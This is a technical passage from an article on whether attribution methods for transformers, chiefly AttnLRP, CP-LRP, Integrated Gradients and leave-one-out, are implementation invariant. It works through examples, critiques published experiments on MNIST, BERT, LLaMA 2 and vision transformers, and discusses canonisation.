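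If the scores from the control, IG, also differ, either the networks are not equivalent or the settings don't match. LOO can also serve as a control because it uses only the model's outputs, and *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) points out that such methods satisfy the axiom automatically.

Software approximates the integral in IG by a sum over a finite number of steps, but IG still works as a control if both networks use the same steps. The two networks have the same gradients at every point on the path, so their sums agree even if both are inaccurate. With different numbers of steps, IG could appear to violate the axiom. In an experiment with 100 synthetic features, *Causal Integrated Gradients* found that the error of its own method's sum was roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps.

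### Refuting invariance and proving it

An attribution method is implementation invariant if it gives the same scores for any two functionally equivalent networks on every input. One pair of equivalent networks with different scores on one input is therefore enough to show that a method is not invariant. For example, AttnLRP gives different scores for (x₁·x₂)·x₃ and x₁·(x₂·x₃) at (2, 3, 4).

Matching attributions don't prove that a method is implementation invariant, however many inputs we test. For example, if we double the query matrix and halve the key matrix, AttnLRP gives the same attributions for every text, because this rewrite doesn't change how many products a path goes through. Testing only this rewrite would miss AttnLRP's violation of implementation invariance.

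A rewrite that exposes the violation on some inputs may not expose it on others. In the three-factor example, x₂ gets 6 from both programs. In linear attention without biases, a single-token text shows no difference, because the query, key and value all come from that token and it gets the whole output in either order of multiplication.

A proof of invariance has to come from the method's definition, like the chain-rule argument for gradients. The hand calculation shows that AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order of multiplication, but measuring how much they do in a trained network requires an experiment.

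### Which rewrites should change the scores

The predicted test results below follow from the multiplier analysis. They are for AttnLRP with ε tending to 0 and biases that absorb their share of the relevance. In the last column, the γ-rule or z⁺-rule replaces the ε-rule in linear layers.

| Rewrite | Input scores with the ε-rule | With the γ-rule or z⁺-rule |
|---|---|---|
| (QKᵀ)V to Q(KᵀV) in linear attention | Change | Change |
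| Softmax to exponentials, a sum and a division | Change | Change |
| (x + b)·k to x·k + b·k | Change | Change |
| Merge the query and key matrices | Same | Can change |
| Invertible change of basis between queries and keys | Same | Can change |
| Add a constant vector to every key, with softmax | Same | Can change |
| Add two neurons that cancel | Same | Can change |
| Double the query matrix and halve the key matrix | Same | Same |

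"Change" means that the scores differ for typical inputs, not for every input.

To see why merging is harmless under the ε-rule, write xⱼ for the vector of the reading token, xᵢ for the token it reads, and W_Q and W_K for the query and key matrices. Leaving out the constant √d, the attention score is

Zⱼᵢ = xⱼ W_Q W_Kᵀ xᵢᵀ

The product rule halves the multiplier m(Zⱼᵢ), and the linear layers follow the chain rule. The multipliers that reach the two tokens through this score are therefore

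½ · m(Zⱼᵢ) · W_Q W_Kᵀ xᵢᵀ for the reading token

½ · m(Zⱼᵢ) · W_K W_Qᵀ xⱼᵀ for the token it reads

W_Q and W_K appear only as the product W_QW_Kᵀ or its transpose, so we can store the product as one merged matrix without changing the scores. We can also replace W_Q with W_QB and W_K with W_K(B⁻¹)ᵀ for any invertible matrix B, because B and B⁻¹ cancel in the product. This is the change of basis in the table, and doubling one matrix while halving the other is a special case. Any query bias has to remain part of the query, because moving it into a separate term changes the number of products on some paths.

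Many current language models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on each token's position. An arbitrary B then changes the function, because it doesn't generally commute with the rotation.

The change of basis does alter the relevance of individual query and key entries. Achtibat and colleagues promote AttnLRP partly as a way to explain such internal quantities, but the axiom only concerns the inputs. The first entry of a query is a different quantity after the change, so its relevance need not stay the same.

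The γ-rule and z⁺-rule break these predictions because they treat positive and negative contributions differently, and a change of basis can change which contributions are positive. Suppose a reading token has the vector (2, 1), the token it reads has the vector (1, −1), and these vectors are also the query and the key. The attention score is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1, and we assume its relevance is also 1. The product rule then gives the reading token's two features relevances of 1 and −0.5.

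An equivalent network uses the sum and difference of the query entries, (3, 1), and half the sum and half the difference of the key entries, (0, 1). The score is again 3·0 + 1·1 = 1. All of the query's relevance, which is 0.5, now lies on its second entry, 2 − 1. The linear rule determines how this 0.5 is divided:

| Rule for linear layers | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, ε tending to 0 | 1, −0.5 | 1, −0.5 |
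| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 1, −0.5 | 0.83, −0.33 |
| z⁺-rule | 1, −0.5 | 0.5, 0 |

Merging the matrices of the second network gives back the first, so the example covers both rewrites.

A method can fail in the same way when we add a constant to every key. Suppose a key entry of 2 is the sum of contributions of 3 and −1 and has a multiplier of 1, so its relevance is 2. The z⁺-rule assigns all of this relevance to the first contribution. If we add a bias of 2, the entry's value and relevance both become 4, and the z⁺-rule assigns 3/5 of that relevance, or 2.4, to the first contribution. The ε-rule assigns 3 to the first contribution in both cases, provided that the bias absorbs its share of the relevance, as it does in *Playing the network backward* (2026).

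The test with cancelling neurons, as in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, has an advantage over the others in the table because a feature that can't affect the output should get a score of zero. In the other tests, when two versions get different scores, it may be unclear which scores are better.

Methods that hold the attention weights constant pass some of these tests trivially, because rewriting the queries and keys can't change their attribution scores. *Playing the network backward* lists CP-LRP and a newer method, DAVE, among these methods. A fair test of CP-LRP would have to involve the values or the choice of which factor to call the value.

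### The experiment on handwritten digits

To run the first test in the table, You et al. built two linear attention networks, one computing (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV). Each network has three learned projections, two matrix multiplications and a linear output layer.

The networks classify images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. You et al. reduced each image from 28×28 to 14×14 pixels and treated the pixels as a sequence of 196 tokens, with an embedding size of 32. They trained the networks for five epochs (passes through the data) using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001. The networks reached 85% accuracy, which is low for MNIST, but the axiom applies regardless of accuracy.

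The attributions explain the score of the predicted class. LOO sets one pixel at a time to zero, and AttnLRP uses ε = 10⁻⁶. You et al. scaled the attributions for each image to sum to one, computed Pearson correlations between them, and averaged these over the dataset. The Pearson correlation is 1 if one set of scores is an increasing linear function of the other, and near 0 if there is no linear relation.

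| Method | Between the two networks | "Left" network and LOO | "Right" network and LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IG | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The first column is the invariance test. IG passes and AttnLRP fails, as the theory predicts. IG's negative correlation with LOO shows that a method can pass this test and still disagree strongly with a chosen reference.

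You and colleagues use the labels "left" and "right" inconsistently. When they derive the violation, they call (x₁·x₂)·x₃ left-associative, which corresponds to (QKᵀ)V. When they describe the experiment, they call (QKᵀ)V right-associative and Q(KᵀV) left-associative. The 0.79 doesn't depend on the labels, but the inconsistency makes it unclear which formula has the correlation of 0.07 with LOO and which has −0.07.

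A more serious question is whether the two networks had the same weights. The main text describes training with shared weights, which would make the functions identical, but the appendix describes training each model for five epochs. If the weights differed, the networks would generally compute different functions, and a correlation of 0.79 would not be evidence of a violation.

The control results make this unlikely. To four decimal places, IG's attributions for the two networks have a correlation of 1.0000, and their correlation with LOO is −0.3707 in both networks. Independently trained networks would almost certainly not agree this closely. Anyone repeating the experiment could remove the doubt by explicitly copying the weights and comparing the outputs.

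The shares derived earlier for linear attention also predict how the scores in such a network should relate to each other. Assume that the network has no biases and that IG uses a baseline of zeros. The output is then a sum of terms, each with one pixel that supplies the query and one that supplies the key and value. For a given pixel, let a be the sum of the terms in which it supplies the query, b the sum of those in which it supplies the key and value, and s the single term in which it does both. Its scores are:

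| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| AttnLRP on (QKᵀ)V | ¼a + ¾b |
| AttnLRP on Q(KᵀV) | ½a + ½b |
| IG | ⅓a + ⅔b |
| LOO | a + b − s |

The IG score is two thirds of the first AttnLRP score plus one third of the second. In the earlier two-token example, the first token's AttnLRP scores were 1.5 and 1, which gives ⅔·1.5 + ⅓·1 = 1.33, matching its IG score. Checking this relation in a real network is a stricter test of the software than checking whether the scores change.

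The LOO score is twice the AttnLRP score on Q(KᵀV), minus s. With 196 tokens, each pixel takes part in 391 terms, and s is only one of them. Unless s is unusually large, the correlation between AttnLRP on Q(KᵀV) and LOO should therefore be close to 1. But You et al. found correlations close to 0 for both networks.

So halving products can't by itself explain the poor agreement with LOO. Biases are one possible cause, because they add terms with fewer than three input-dependent factors, to which these formulas don't apply, and because You et al.'s ε-rule leaves biases out of its denominators. The 0.79 is still evidence of a violation, since the two networks differ only in the order of multiplication, but its size may depend on how biases are treated as well as on the product rule.

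### Errors that imitate or hide a violation

Two programs that compute the same function on paper can round differently. Single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits, and adding the same 196 terms in another order can change the last few. Repeating the test in double precision, with about 16 digits, makes differences from rounding much smaller but leaves a real violation almost unchanged. The control's largest difference roughly indicates how much rounding error to expect. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) similarly check their proofs of conservation to machine precision in *HiLRP*, a version of LRP for vision transformers.

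Values close to zero can make a method appear to violate implementation invariance even when the analysis predicts no violation. In the change-of-basis example, the second network has a key entry of ½ − ½ = 0. Its multiplier is 1.5, but its relevance, which is its value times its multiplier, is zero. If the software passes multipliers back, the features of the token being read get relevances of 1 and −0.5, as in the first network. If it passes relevance back, this entry contributes nothing, so the features get 0.25 each and the second score has the wrong sign.

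Exact zeros may be rare, but a value much smaller than ε has nearly the same effect. If a difference appears where the table predicts none, and it shrinks when the test is repeated with a smaller ε, the stabiliser probably caused it. Passing multipliers back avoids the problem.

Scaling scores to sum to one can also mislead, because attributions can be negative. If the scores for three features are (3, −1, −1) in one network and (3, −2, −2) in the other, their correlation is 1. The first set already sums to 1, but the second sums to −1, so scaling turns it into (−3, 2, 2) and the correlation becomes −1. Dividing by a positive sum doesn't change a Pearson correlation, so scaling can only make this comparison worse. When the sum is close to zero, the scaled scores become very large, which would distort any comparison of their sizes.

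In a network without biases, this problem wouldn't affect AttnLRP's correlation between the two MNIST networks, because both sets of scores sum to the same output and scaling divides them by the same number. The problem could affect the correlations with LOO, whose scores may have a different total.

Correlation has the opposite weakness because it ignores differences of scale. When we split softmax into simpler operations and used linear approximations for the exponential and reciprocal, the scores fell from (1.18, −0.59) to (0.59, −0.29). Apart from rounding, one network's scores are half the other's, which violates the axiom, but their correlation is exactly 1, so a test that reports only correlations would miss the violation.

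Such differences in scale occur in practice. Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five image models with operations for which it has no published rules, and used ordinary gradients for those operations. The total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep inside the network or grew several times too large. The heatmaps still highlighted the right objects, because a map can peak in the right place whatever its total. The researchers therefore recommend checking conservation separately from localisation.

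Zero-valued features can make agreement look better than it is. If black pixels enter the network as zeros, LOO, IG and AttnLRP give them a score of zero in both networks. Most of an MNIST image is black, so these pixels may account for much of the correlation. Computing the correlation over only the nonzero pixels would avoid this.

A simple alternative to correlation is the largest difference between the two scores of any feature, divided by the largest absolute score. In the earlier linear attention example, the two tokens' scores were (1.5, 8.5) and (1, 9), so this measure is 0.5/9, or about 6%. It detects differences in scale and doesn't require normalising the scores to sum to one. Reporting it for the control as well shows whether the difference is larger than rounding could produce.

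## Whether the violations make explanations less accurate

A test for implementation invariance doesn't show whether a method's scores describe the model well. For example, a method that gives every feature a score of zero passes the test, while AttnLRP fails it even though it returns exact Shapley values for a single bias-free layer of linear attention that computes Q(KᵀV).

Violations do put a limit on accuracy. LOO, Shapley values and any other reference that depends only on the function give the same scores for two equivalent networks, so a method whose scores differ between the two can match the reference for at most one of them. If the method's two sets of scores have a Pearson correlation of r with each other, the average of their correlations with any reference is at most

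√((1 + r)/2)

This holds because a correlation is the cosine of an angle, and the best compromise between two directions lies halfway between them. In the MNIST experiment by You and colleagues, r averaged 0.79, so the limit is about 0.95. AttnLRP's correlations with LOO were close to zero in both networks, so the violation alone accounts for only a small part of the disagreement.

### Removal tests

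Besides correlation with LOO, researchers often measure accuracy with removal tests. These remove features one after another in the order of their scores and record the output after each step. If the scores are accurate, removing the most relevant features first (MoRF) should lower the output quickly, and removing the least relevant first (LeRF) should keep it high for as long as possible. For each order, the area under the curve is essentially the average output over the n steps:

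A = (1/n) · Σₖ f(x without the first k features)

The result of the test is the area between the two curves:

Δ = A(LeRF) − A(MoRF)

The function y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ outputs 7 at (5, 3, −1). If a method gives the features scores of 5, 3 and −1, removing the most relevant feature first gives outputs of 2, −1 and 0, which average ⅓. Removing the least relevant first gives 8, 5 and 0, which average 4⅓, so the difference Δ is 4. The opposite ranking would give −4, and random rankings would give zero on average. Published tests differ in how they remove features and scale the areas, so values of Δ are comparable only within one test on one model.

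Δ depends only on the ranking of the features, so a violation that changes the scores but not the ranking does not affect it. In the earlier softmax example, AttnLRP gave the second logit a score of −0.59 when treating softmax as one operation and 0.56 when treating it as several. The first logit ranks higher in both cases, so Δ is the same.

### AttnLRP and CP-LRP on BERT

You et al. used both measures to compare AttnLRP with CP-LRP on two versions of the 12-layer BERT-base model. Both versions classify film reviews as positive or negative, one from single sentences (the SST dataset) and the other from whole reviews (IMDB). To calculate LOO scores, they masked one token at a time so that other tokens could not attend to it, and measured the change in the predicted class's score. In the removal tests, they removed single tokens on SST and blocks of 16 neighbouring tokens on IMDB, where the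 longer texts would otherwise need more computation.

| Method | SST, correlation with LOO | SST, Δ | IMDB, correlation with LOO | IMDB, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Attention Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores the values.

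CP-LRP agrees with LOO much better than AttnLRP does on SST, but the two are almost level on IMDB. In the removal tests, AttnLRP is slightly ahead on SST and CP-LRP is slightly ahead on IMDB. You et al. write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP in such tests, but their figures show this only for SST.

IG, which satisfies implementation invariance, comes last on all four measures. On IMDB, its ranking of the tokens was worse than a random one.

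LOO also scores lower in the removal tests than both versions of LRP, and on IMDB its Δ is less than half of theirs. Part of this gap may arise because LOO scores measure the effect of removing single tokens, while the IMDB test removes blocks of 16. But on SST, where the test removes one token at a time, LOO still scores slightly lower. If we trust the removal tests, a higher correlation with LOO doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation.

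### Problems with LOO as a reference

LOO can miss features that duplicate each other. If a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "superb", deleting either word may change little because the other remains. A simple model of this is

y = max(x₁, x₂) + x₃

At (5, 5, 1), the output is 6. Removing x₁ or x₂ alone does not change the output, so the LOO scores are (0, 0, 1), and LOO ranks x₃, the least important feature, first. Shapley values with a zero baseline are (2.5, 2.5, 1). In a removal test, the LOO ranking has a Δ of −1 and the Shapley ranking has a Δ of 1. A method that handled duplicates well would therefore agree poorly with LOO on such inputs. You et al. suggest that longer reviews contain more correlated features, which could explain why CP-LRP gained so little on IMDB.

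Removing words also produces inputs unlike those the model learned from, as You et al. acknowledge. The output may then change because the text is unusual, not because a particular word mattered. Removal tests share this problem, and late in the test most of the text is gone. Achtibat and colleagues also mention this problem, and note that the results depend on what replaces the missing tokens. They use the area between the two curves because earlier work found it more robust than a single curve.

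The result also depends on what "removing" a token means in an attention layer. The layer in the earlier example reads the values 8 and 4 with weights of ¼ and ¾ and returns 5. If we mask a token, softmax redistributes its weight to the other token. Without the value 8 the output is 4, and without the value 4 it is 8, so the LOO scores are 1 and −3. If we instead set a token's value to zero and keep the weights, the scores are 2 and 3.

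| Calculation | Token with value 8 | Token with value 4 |
|---|---|---|
| LOO, masking the token | 1 | −3 |
| LOO, setting its value to zero | 2 | 3 |
| CP-LRP | 2 | 3 |
| AttnLRP, relevance of the values only | 1 | 1.5 |

In this layer, CP-LRP matches LOO exactly under one definition of removal and gets the sign of a token wrong under the other. For a token with weight a and value v in a layer with output O, masking gives

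LOO = a·(v − O) / (1 − a)

The derivative of the output with respect to the token's logit is a·(v − O). Masking therefore measures how tokens compete for attention weight, which AttnLRP's softmax rule takes into account and CP-LRP ignores. If O is near zero and the token's weight is small, masking gives roughly a·v, as CP-LRP does. You et al. used masking, so CP-LRP's treatment of a single attention layer doesn't by itself explain its better agreement with LOO on SST.

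### Which layers make the difference

You et al. also switched from AttnLRP's attention rules to CP-LRP's in only some of BERT's 12 layers. Their full results include the following:

| Layers with CP-LRP's rule | SST, correlation with LOO | SST, Δ | IMDB, correlation with LOO | IMDB, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 1–9 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 6.41 |
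| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 6.49 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, changing only layers 7–12 raises the correlation with LOO to 0.55, compared with 0.52 when all 12 layers are changed. AttnLRP's rules therefore don't seem to lower the correlation in the early layers and may even raise it slightly. Changing only layer 10 gives the largest single-layer gain, while changing only layer 1 or only layer 12 leaves the correlation at 0.22. You et al. conclude that passing relevance through softmax causes the most error in the middle and late layers.

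The IMDB results don't fit this conclusion well. Changing the first seven, eight or nine layers gave the highest correlation, 0.30. Changing only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

They also describe the gains as consistent across both measures, but on SST the combination with the highest correlation, layers 7–12, has a lower Δ than AttnLRP. Changing layer 1 in addition to layers 2–12 lowers Δ from 0.98 to 0.79, although the correlation with LOO stays at 0.52. Compared with a drop that large, the 0.04 difference between AttnLRP and CP-LRP on SST means little, especially as the published tables give no margins of error.

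### Whether softmax is to blame

CP-LRP differs from AttnLRP in two ways. It passes no relevance through the softmax, and it gives the values all of the attention output's relevance instead of half. You et al. acknowledge that the gap between the methods reflects both changes, but they still call the softmax step a major source of error. Separating the two effects would take four methods:

| | No relevance through softmax | Relevance through softmax |
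|---|---|---|
| Values get all the relevance | CP-LRP | Chain rule |
| Values get half | Not tested | AttnLRP |

Halving the values' relevance can change a token's share of the total even without the softmax rule. Transformers have skip connections, which add the output of each attention layer to the reading token's own vector. Suppose that vector contributes 5 to a result of 10, and the attention layer, which reads two other tokens, contributes the other 5. CP-LRP gives 5 to the reading token and 2 and 3 to the others, so the others get half of the total. If we halve the values' relevance and discard the rest, the scores are 5, 1 and 1.5, and the others get only a third.

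This effect grows with depth. Halving shrinks relevance that passes through the values of six attention layers to 1/64 of its size, but doesn't shrink relevance that stays on the skip connections. Halving could therefore lower AttnLRP's correlation with LOO even if its softmax rule were perfect. The untested method in the table would be easy to run, since it only requires holding the attention weights constant and halving the relevance of the values.

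Even if such an experiment showed that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes errors, those errors wouldn't come from a violation of implementation invariance, because the rule follows the chain rule.

### Results on other language models and on cells

AttnLRP outperformed CP-LRP in its original tests, which were removal tests that Achtibat and colleagues ran on LLaMA 2-7b in 2024. Δ was 10.93 for AttnLRP and 7.85 for CP-LRP when the model predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles, and 2.50 and 1.72 on IMDB reviews. The reported margins of error were at most 0.13, so these differences are much too large to be noise.

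It is less clear that the attention rules caused the differences in scores. For ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the published form of CP-LRP scored 2.53. But AttnLRP used the γ-rule for linear layers, and CP-LRP scored 6.06 when it did the same, so nearly all of the gap came from the rule for linear layers.

Achtibat et al. found a similar pattern in question answering, where they checked whether the most relevant token was inside the correct answer in the text. On Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention layers, it was in 94% of cases with AttnLRP and 91% with CP-LRP. On Mixtral 8x7b, the figures were 96% and 50%. They attribute the larger gap to Mixtral's additional components: a softmax that chooses between groups of neurons called experts, and gated feed-forward layers. LLaMA 2 also has gated feed-forward layers, which may account for part of its gap.

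More recent results come from models that read the activity of genes in single cells. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, explained how such models recognise types of cells. Two of the models were versions of Cell2Sentence, which adapts language models to read a cell as a list of gene names sorted by activity. They are based on the language models Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B. The third was scGPT, a transformer that also receives the activity values. The removal tests put the attention rules close together:

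| Model and task | Δ for AttnLRP | Δ for CP-LRP's attention rule |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| BERT, IMDB | 6.36 | 6.75 |
| LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia | 10.93 | 7.85 |
| LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | 2.50 | 1.72 |
| ViT-B-16, both with the γ-rule | 6.19 | 6.06 |
| Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | 1.283 | 1.198 |
| Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | 0.945 | 1.085 |
| scGPT | 5.140 | 4.948 |

AttnLRP scores better than CP-LRP in six of the eight rows, but the difference exceeds 15% only on LLaMA 2. The kind of text doesn't determine which rule is better, since IMDB reviews give opposite results on BERT and LLaMA 2. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose the rules for each of their models by test result, using CP-LRP's rule for Gemma2 and AttnLRP's for the other two. IG's scores varied much more between models than either method's, with 1.160 on Pythia, 0.068 on Gemma2 and −1.576 on scGPT.

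The same study also compared the rankings directly, on a model that predicts how cells respond when an experimenter alters a gene. Replacing AttnLRP's attention rule with CP-LRP's barely changed the ranking of the genes by relevance. The rank correlation was 0.999 for genes in the same cell and 0.946 for genes in all the cells that the model processed together.

This agreement is weaker than it sounds because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues swapped the rule in only two of the model's 14 layers. The first 12 are the transformer layers of scGPT, and the last two, where the rule was swapped, form a module called STATE, in which cells attend to one another. Relevance that stays within a cell can bypass this attention through the skip connections, which probably explains the correlation of 0.999. The figure of 0.946 is more informative, but it still reflects a change in only those two layers.

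### Localisation in images

For images, researchers often check whether the relevance falls on the object the model recognised. *Playing the network backward* describes an LRP-like method that holds the attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does. On ViT-B/16, the method scored 0.711 for localisation, measured against pixel-level outlines of the objects. Using the full gradient through the attention layers instead lowered the score to 0.624.

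The full gradient corresponds to the chain-rule cell in the table of four methods, not to AttnLRP, because it gives all of the relevance to the values and all of it again to the attention weights. The usual rule also covers the layer that computes the values, so switching to the full gradient changed more than the treatment of softmax. The result suggests that passing gradients through attention can blur a heatmap, but it doesn't show that AttnLRP's rules blur it.

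AttnLRP scored 0.644 for localisation in that study. It had the best results when the researchers removed the most relevant pixels first. As they removed up to 20% of the pixels, the output averaged 6.43 for AttnLRP and 7.48 for their own method (lower is better). Their method outlines the object more precisely, but AttnLRP better identifies what the prediction depends on. The paper notes that sharper heatmaps can leave out evidence the network used outside the object, such as the background.

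Nishankar and colleagues compared AttnLRP's softmax rule with CP-LRP's approach when they designed HiLRP. On ViT-B, AttnLRP's rule localised objects better, although the fall from 0.711 to 0.624 might suggest the opposite. But in their ablation it kept only 29% of the relevance, compared with 82% for CP-LRP. The hidden bias could account for the missing relevance. The researchers chose CP-LRP to make the scores add up to the output as nearly as possible, rather than for its accuracy.

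They also doubt both usual tests for vision transformers. Masking parts of an image barely changed their models' predictions, so Faithfulness Correlation, a common measure based on masking, gave little more than noise for every method. In localisation tests, a fixed blob in the centre of the image did as well as or better than most real methods, because the test images tend to show large objects in the middle. They therefore compared attributions with sampled Shapley values, which depend only on the model's outputs.

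In language, explanations can be checked against grammar without removing words. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses subject–verb agreement to compare versions of LRP, including AttnLRP, with another method on BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", so that word should get most of the credit. This assumes that the model follows the grammar, but a model could choose "are" because of some other pattern in the text.

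### Measuring the cost of a violation

All of these comparisons apply different rules to the same implementation of a model. To measure how a violation affects the accuracy of explanations, one would have to apply the same rule to two equivalent implementations and run the accuracy tests on both. You et al.'s MNIST networks come closest to this, but they are tiny, and their attributions agree with LOO so poorly that the comparison provides little evidence.

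BERT would be a better candidate because its queries include a bias. Computing each attention score as x·k + b·k instead of (x + b)·k leaves BERT's outputs unchanged but changes the relevance AttnLRP gives to the keys. If Δ and the correlation with LOO barely changed, this violation would matter little for anyone using AttnLRP to explain BERT. If they changed as much as they do between AttnLRP and CP-LRP, published comparisons of the two methods would partly reflect how programmers wrote the attention layer.

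## Ways to remove the dependence, and the case for keeping it

One way to stop explanations from depending on how a network is implemented is to rewrite every network in a standard form before explaining it. Researchers call this canonisation and developed it mainly for BatchNorm, a layer in many image classifiers.

### Folding BatchNorm into its neighbours

BatchNorm shifts and rescales each neuron's value. After training, it does so with fixed numbers:

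BN(z) = γ·(z − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are a stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. If z = wx + b comes from a linear layer, the two layers together are equivalent to a single linear layer with

w_new = γw/σ

b_new = γ(b − μ)/σ + β

Earlier LRP work skipped BatchNorm in the backward pass. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues, 2020) instead merges BatchNorm with the nearest linear or convolutional layer and applies LRP to the result.

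To see what merging changes, suppose two neurons have the values 5 and 3. BatchNorm subtracts 4 from the first and leaves the second alone, and the next neuron adds the results to get 1 + 3 = 4. The merged network computes 5 + 3 − 4 in one step. The two neurons then get these scores:

| Rule | BatchNorm separate | BatchNorm merged |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rule everywhere, biases absorb their share | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |
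| ε-rule, but skipping BatchNorm | 1, 3 | 5, 3 |
| z⁺-rule everywhere | 1, 3 | 2.5, 1.5 |

Merging does not change the result in the first row, because the ε-rule follows the chain rule through both versions. Canonisation therefore matters for people who skip BatchNorm or use rules that favour positive contributions.

Guillemot and colleagues compared merging with skipping by looking at heatmaps. They preferred merging for convolutional networks, but found the heatmaps for fully connected networks with BatchNorm unusable either way. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, measured the effect on photographs from 50 classes. For faithfulness, they blurred the most relevant regions first and recorded how far the output fell. For localisation, they measured the share of relevance inside a box around the object. The results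 below use the α2β1 rule set, which gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones, and higher is better in every column:

| Network | Faithfulness, original | Faithfulness, canonised | Localisation, original | Localisation, canonised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
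| DenseNet-121 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Canonisation helped DenseNet most. It made EfficientNet's explanations worse, but with another set of LRP rules, EfficientNet's scores improved on both measures. Pahde and colleagues conclude that canonisation is an extra option to try, and mention that users could also canonise only parts of a network. But if users canonise only when it improves test results, their explanations still depend on which form of the network they choose.

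The rewriting can also be awkward. DenseNet places a ReLU between BatchNorm and the next convolution, so Pahde and colleagues first had to swap the two layers and replace the ReLU with a new activation function. If BatchNorm comes directly before a convolution that pads the image's edges, the merged bias varies with position in the image, which a standard convolution can't represent.

Merging BatchNorm also leaves other differences between equivalent networks, such as an extra pair of neurons whose outputs cancel. To remove all of them, canonisation would have to turn every pair of equivalent networks into the same network. Comparing the results would then show whether any two networks are equivalent, and deciding that is impractical for large networks.

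### Treating an attention block as one operation

Transformers mostly use LayerNorm, which computes its mean and divisor from the current input, so it can't be merged into a linear layer the way BatchNorm can. You et al. note that canonising BatchNorm also doesn't change the rules for products and softmax. They suggest applying the same idea to larger attention blocks, so that relevance passes through each block in one step. They expect this to reduce the dependence on the order of multiplication and the errors from softmax, but they didn't test it or specify a rule for the block.

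A simple rule would compute Gradient × Input for the whole block and rescale the scores to add up to the incoming relevance. For q·k·v, this gives each factor a third of the relevance. With softmax, however, the total before rescaling can have the wrong sign. Suppose a token attends to the values 8 and 1 with logits of 0 and 1.5. The weights are 0.18 and 0.82, and the output is 2.28. Under Gradient × Input, the values receive a total of 2.28 and the queries and keys receive −3.13, so the scores add up to −0.85. Rescaling them to 2.28 would multiply every score by −2.7, which reverses all the signs.

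Applying IG to each block avoids this, because its scores always add up to the change in the block's output between baseline and input. It would also reduce the linearisation error at softmax, since it doesn't rely only on the slope at the actual input. But with 50 steps it needs 50 backward passes through every block, about as much computation as running 50-step IG on the whole network. A block may need fewer steps than the whole network because it computes a simpler function.

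Someone also has to decide where each block begins and ends, and that choice can change the scores. Take a query x + 1, where the 1 is a bias, and multiply it by a key k. At x = 1 and k = 1, the result is 2. If the block starts after the query is computed, IG gives the query and the key 1 each, and the query's score splits into 0.5 for x and 0.5 for the bias. If the block starts at x, so that it includes the layer that computes the query, IG gives x 0.5 and the key 1.5.

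With this choice of rule, the size of the block determines how much the method depends on the implementation. If a block contains a single product, the method reduces to the halving rule, because IG splits a product of two factors equally. If a block contains the whole network, the method is ordinary IG. For block sizes in between, rewriting the inside of a block doesn't change the scores, but moving its boundary can.

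*Playing the network backward* already treats part of an attention layer as one step, combining the layer that computes the values with the multiplication by the attention weights. But it holds the attention weights constant, which leaves out the softmax, the queries and the keys, so it doesn't test You and colleagues' proposal.

### Counting the factors

A rule for products can avoid depending on bracketing if it splits the attribution by the number of input-dependent factors on each side. For a product u·v in which u contains n factors and v contains m, u gets n/(n + m) of the attribution and v gets the rest. In (x₁·x₂)·x₃ = 24, the bracket contains two factors and gets 16, which splits equally between x₁ and x₂, and x₃ gets the other 8. Each input also gets 8 in x₁·(x₂·x₃), because x₁ gets 8 and the bracket's 16 splits equally between x₂ and x₃.

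Linear attention works the same way. In (QKᵀ)V, an attention score contains two factors and the value contains one, so the score gets two thirds of the term, which is split equally between the query and the key. In Q(KᵀV), the query gets one third first, and the key and value split the rest equally. Each factor therefore gets a third of the term in both orders.

This works for any function that has no biases and whose terms all have N factors. On the way from the output to an input, each product multiplies the relevance by the count of one factor over the count of the whole product. These fractions cancel along the path and leave 1/N, as in ⅔ · ½ = ⅓. The rule so returns Gradient × Input divided by N, which equals IG with a baseline of zeros. In the earlier two-token example, Gradient × Input gave scores of 4 and 26, and dividing them by 3 gives IG's 1.33 and 8.67.

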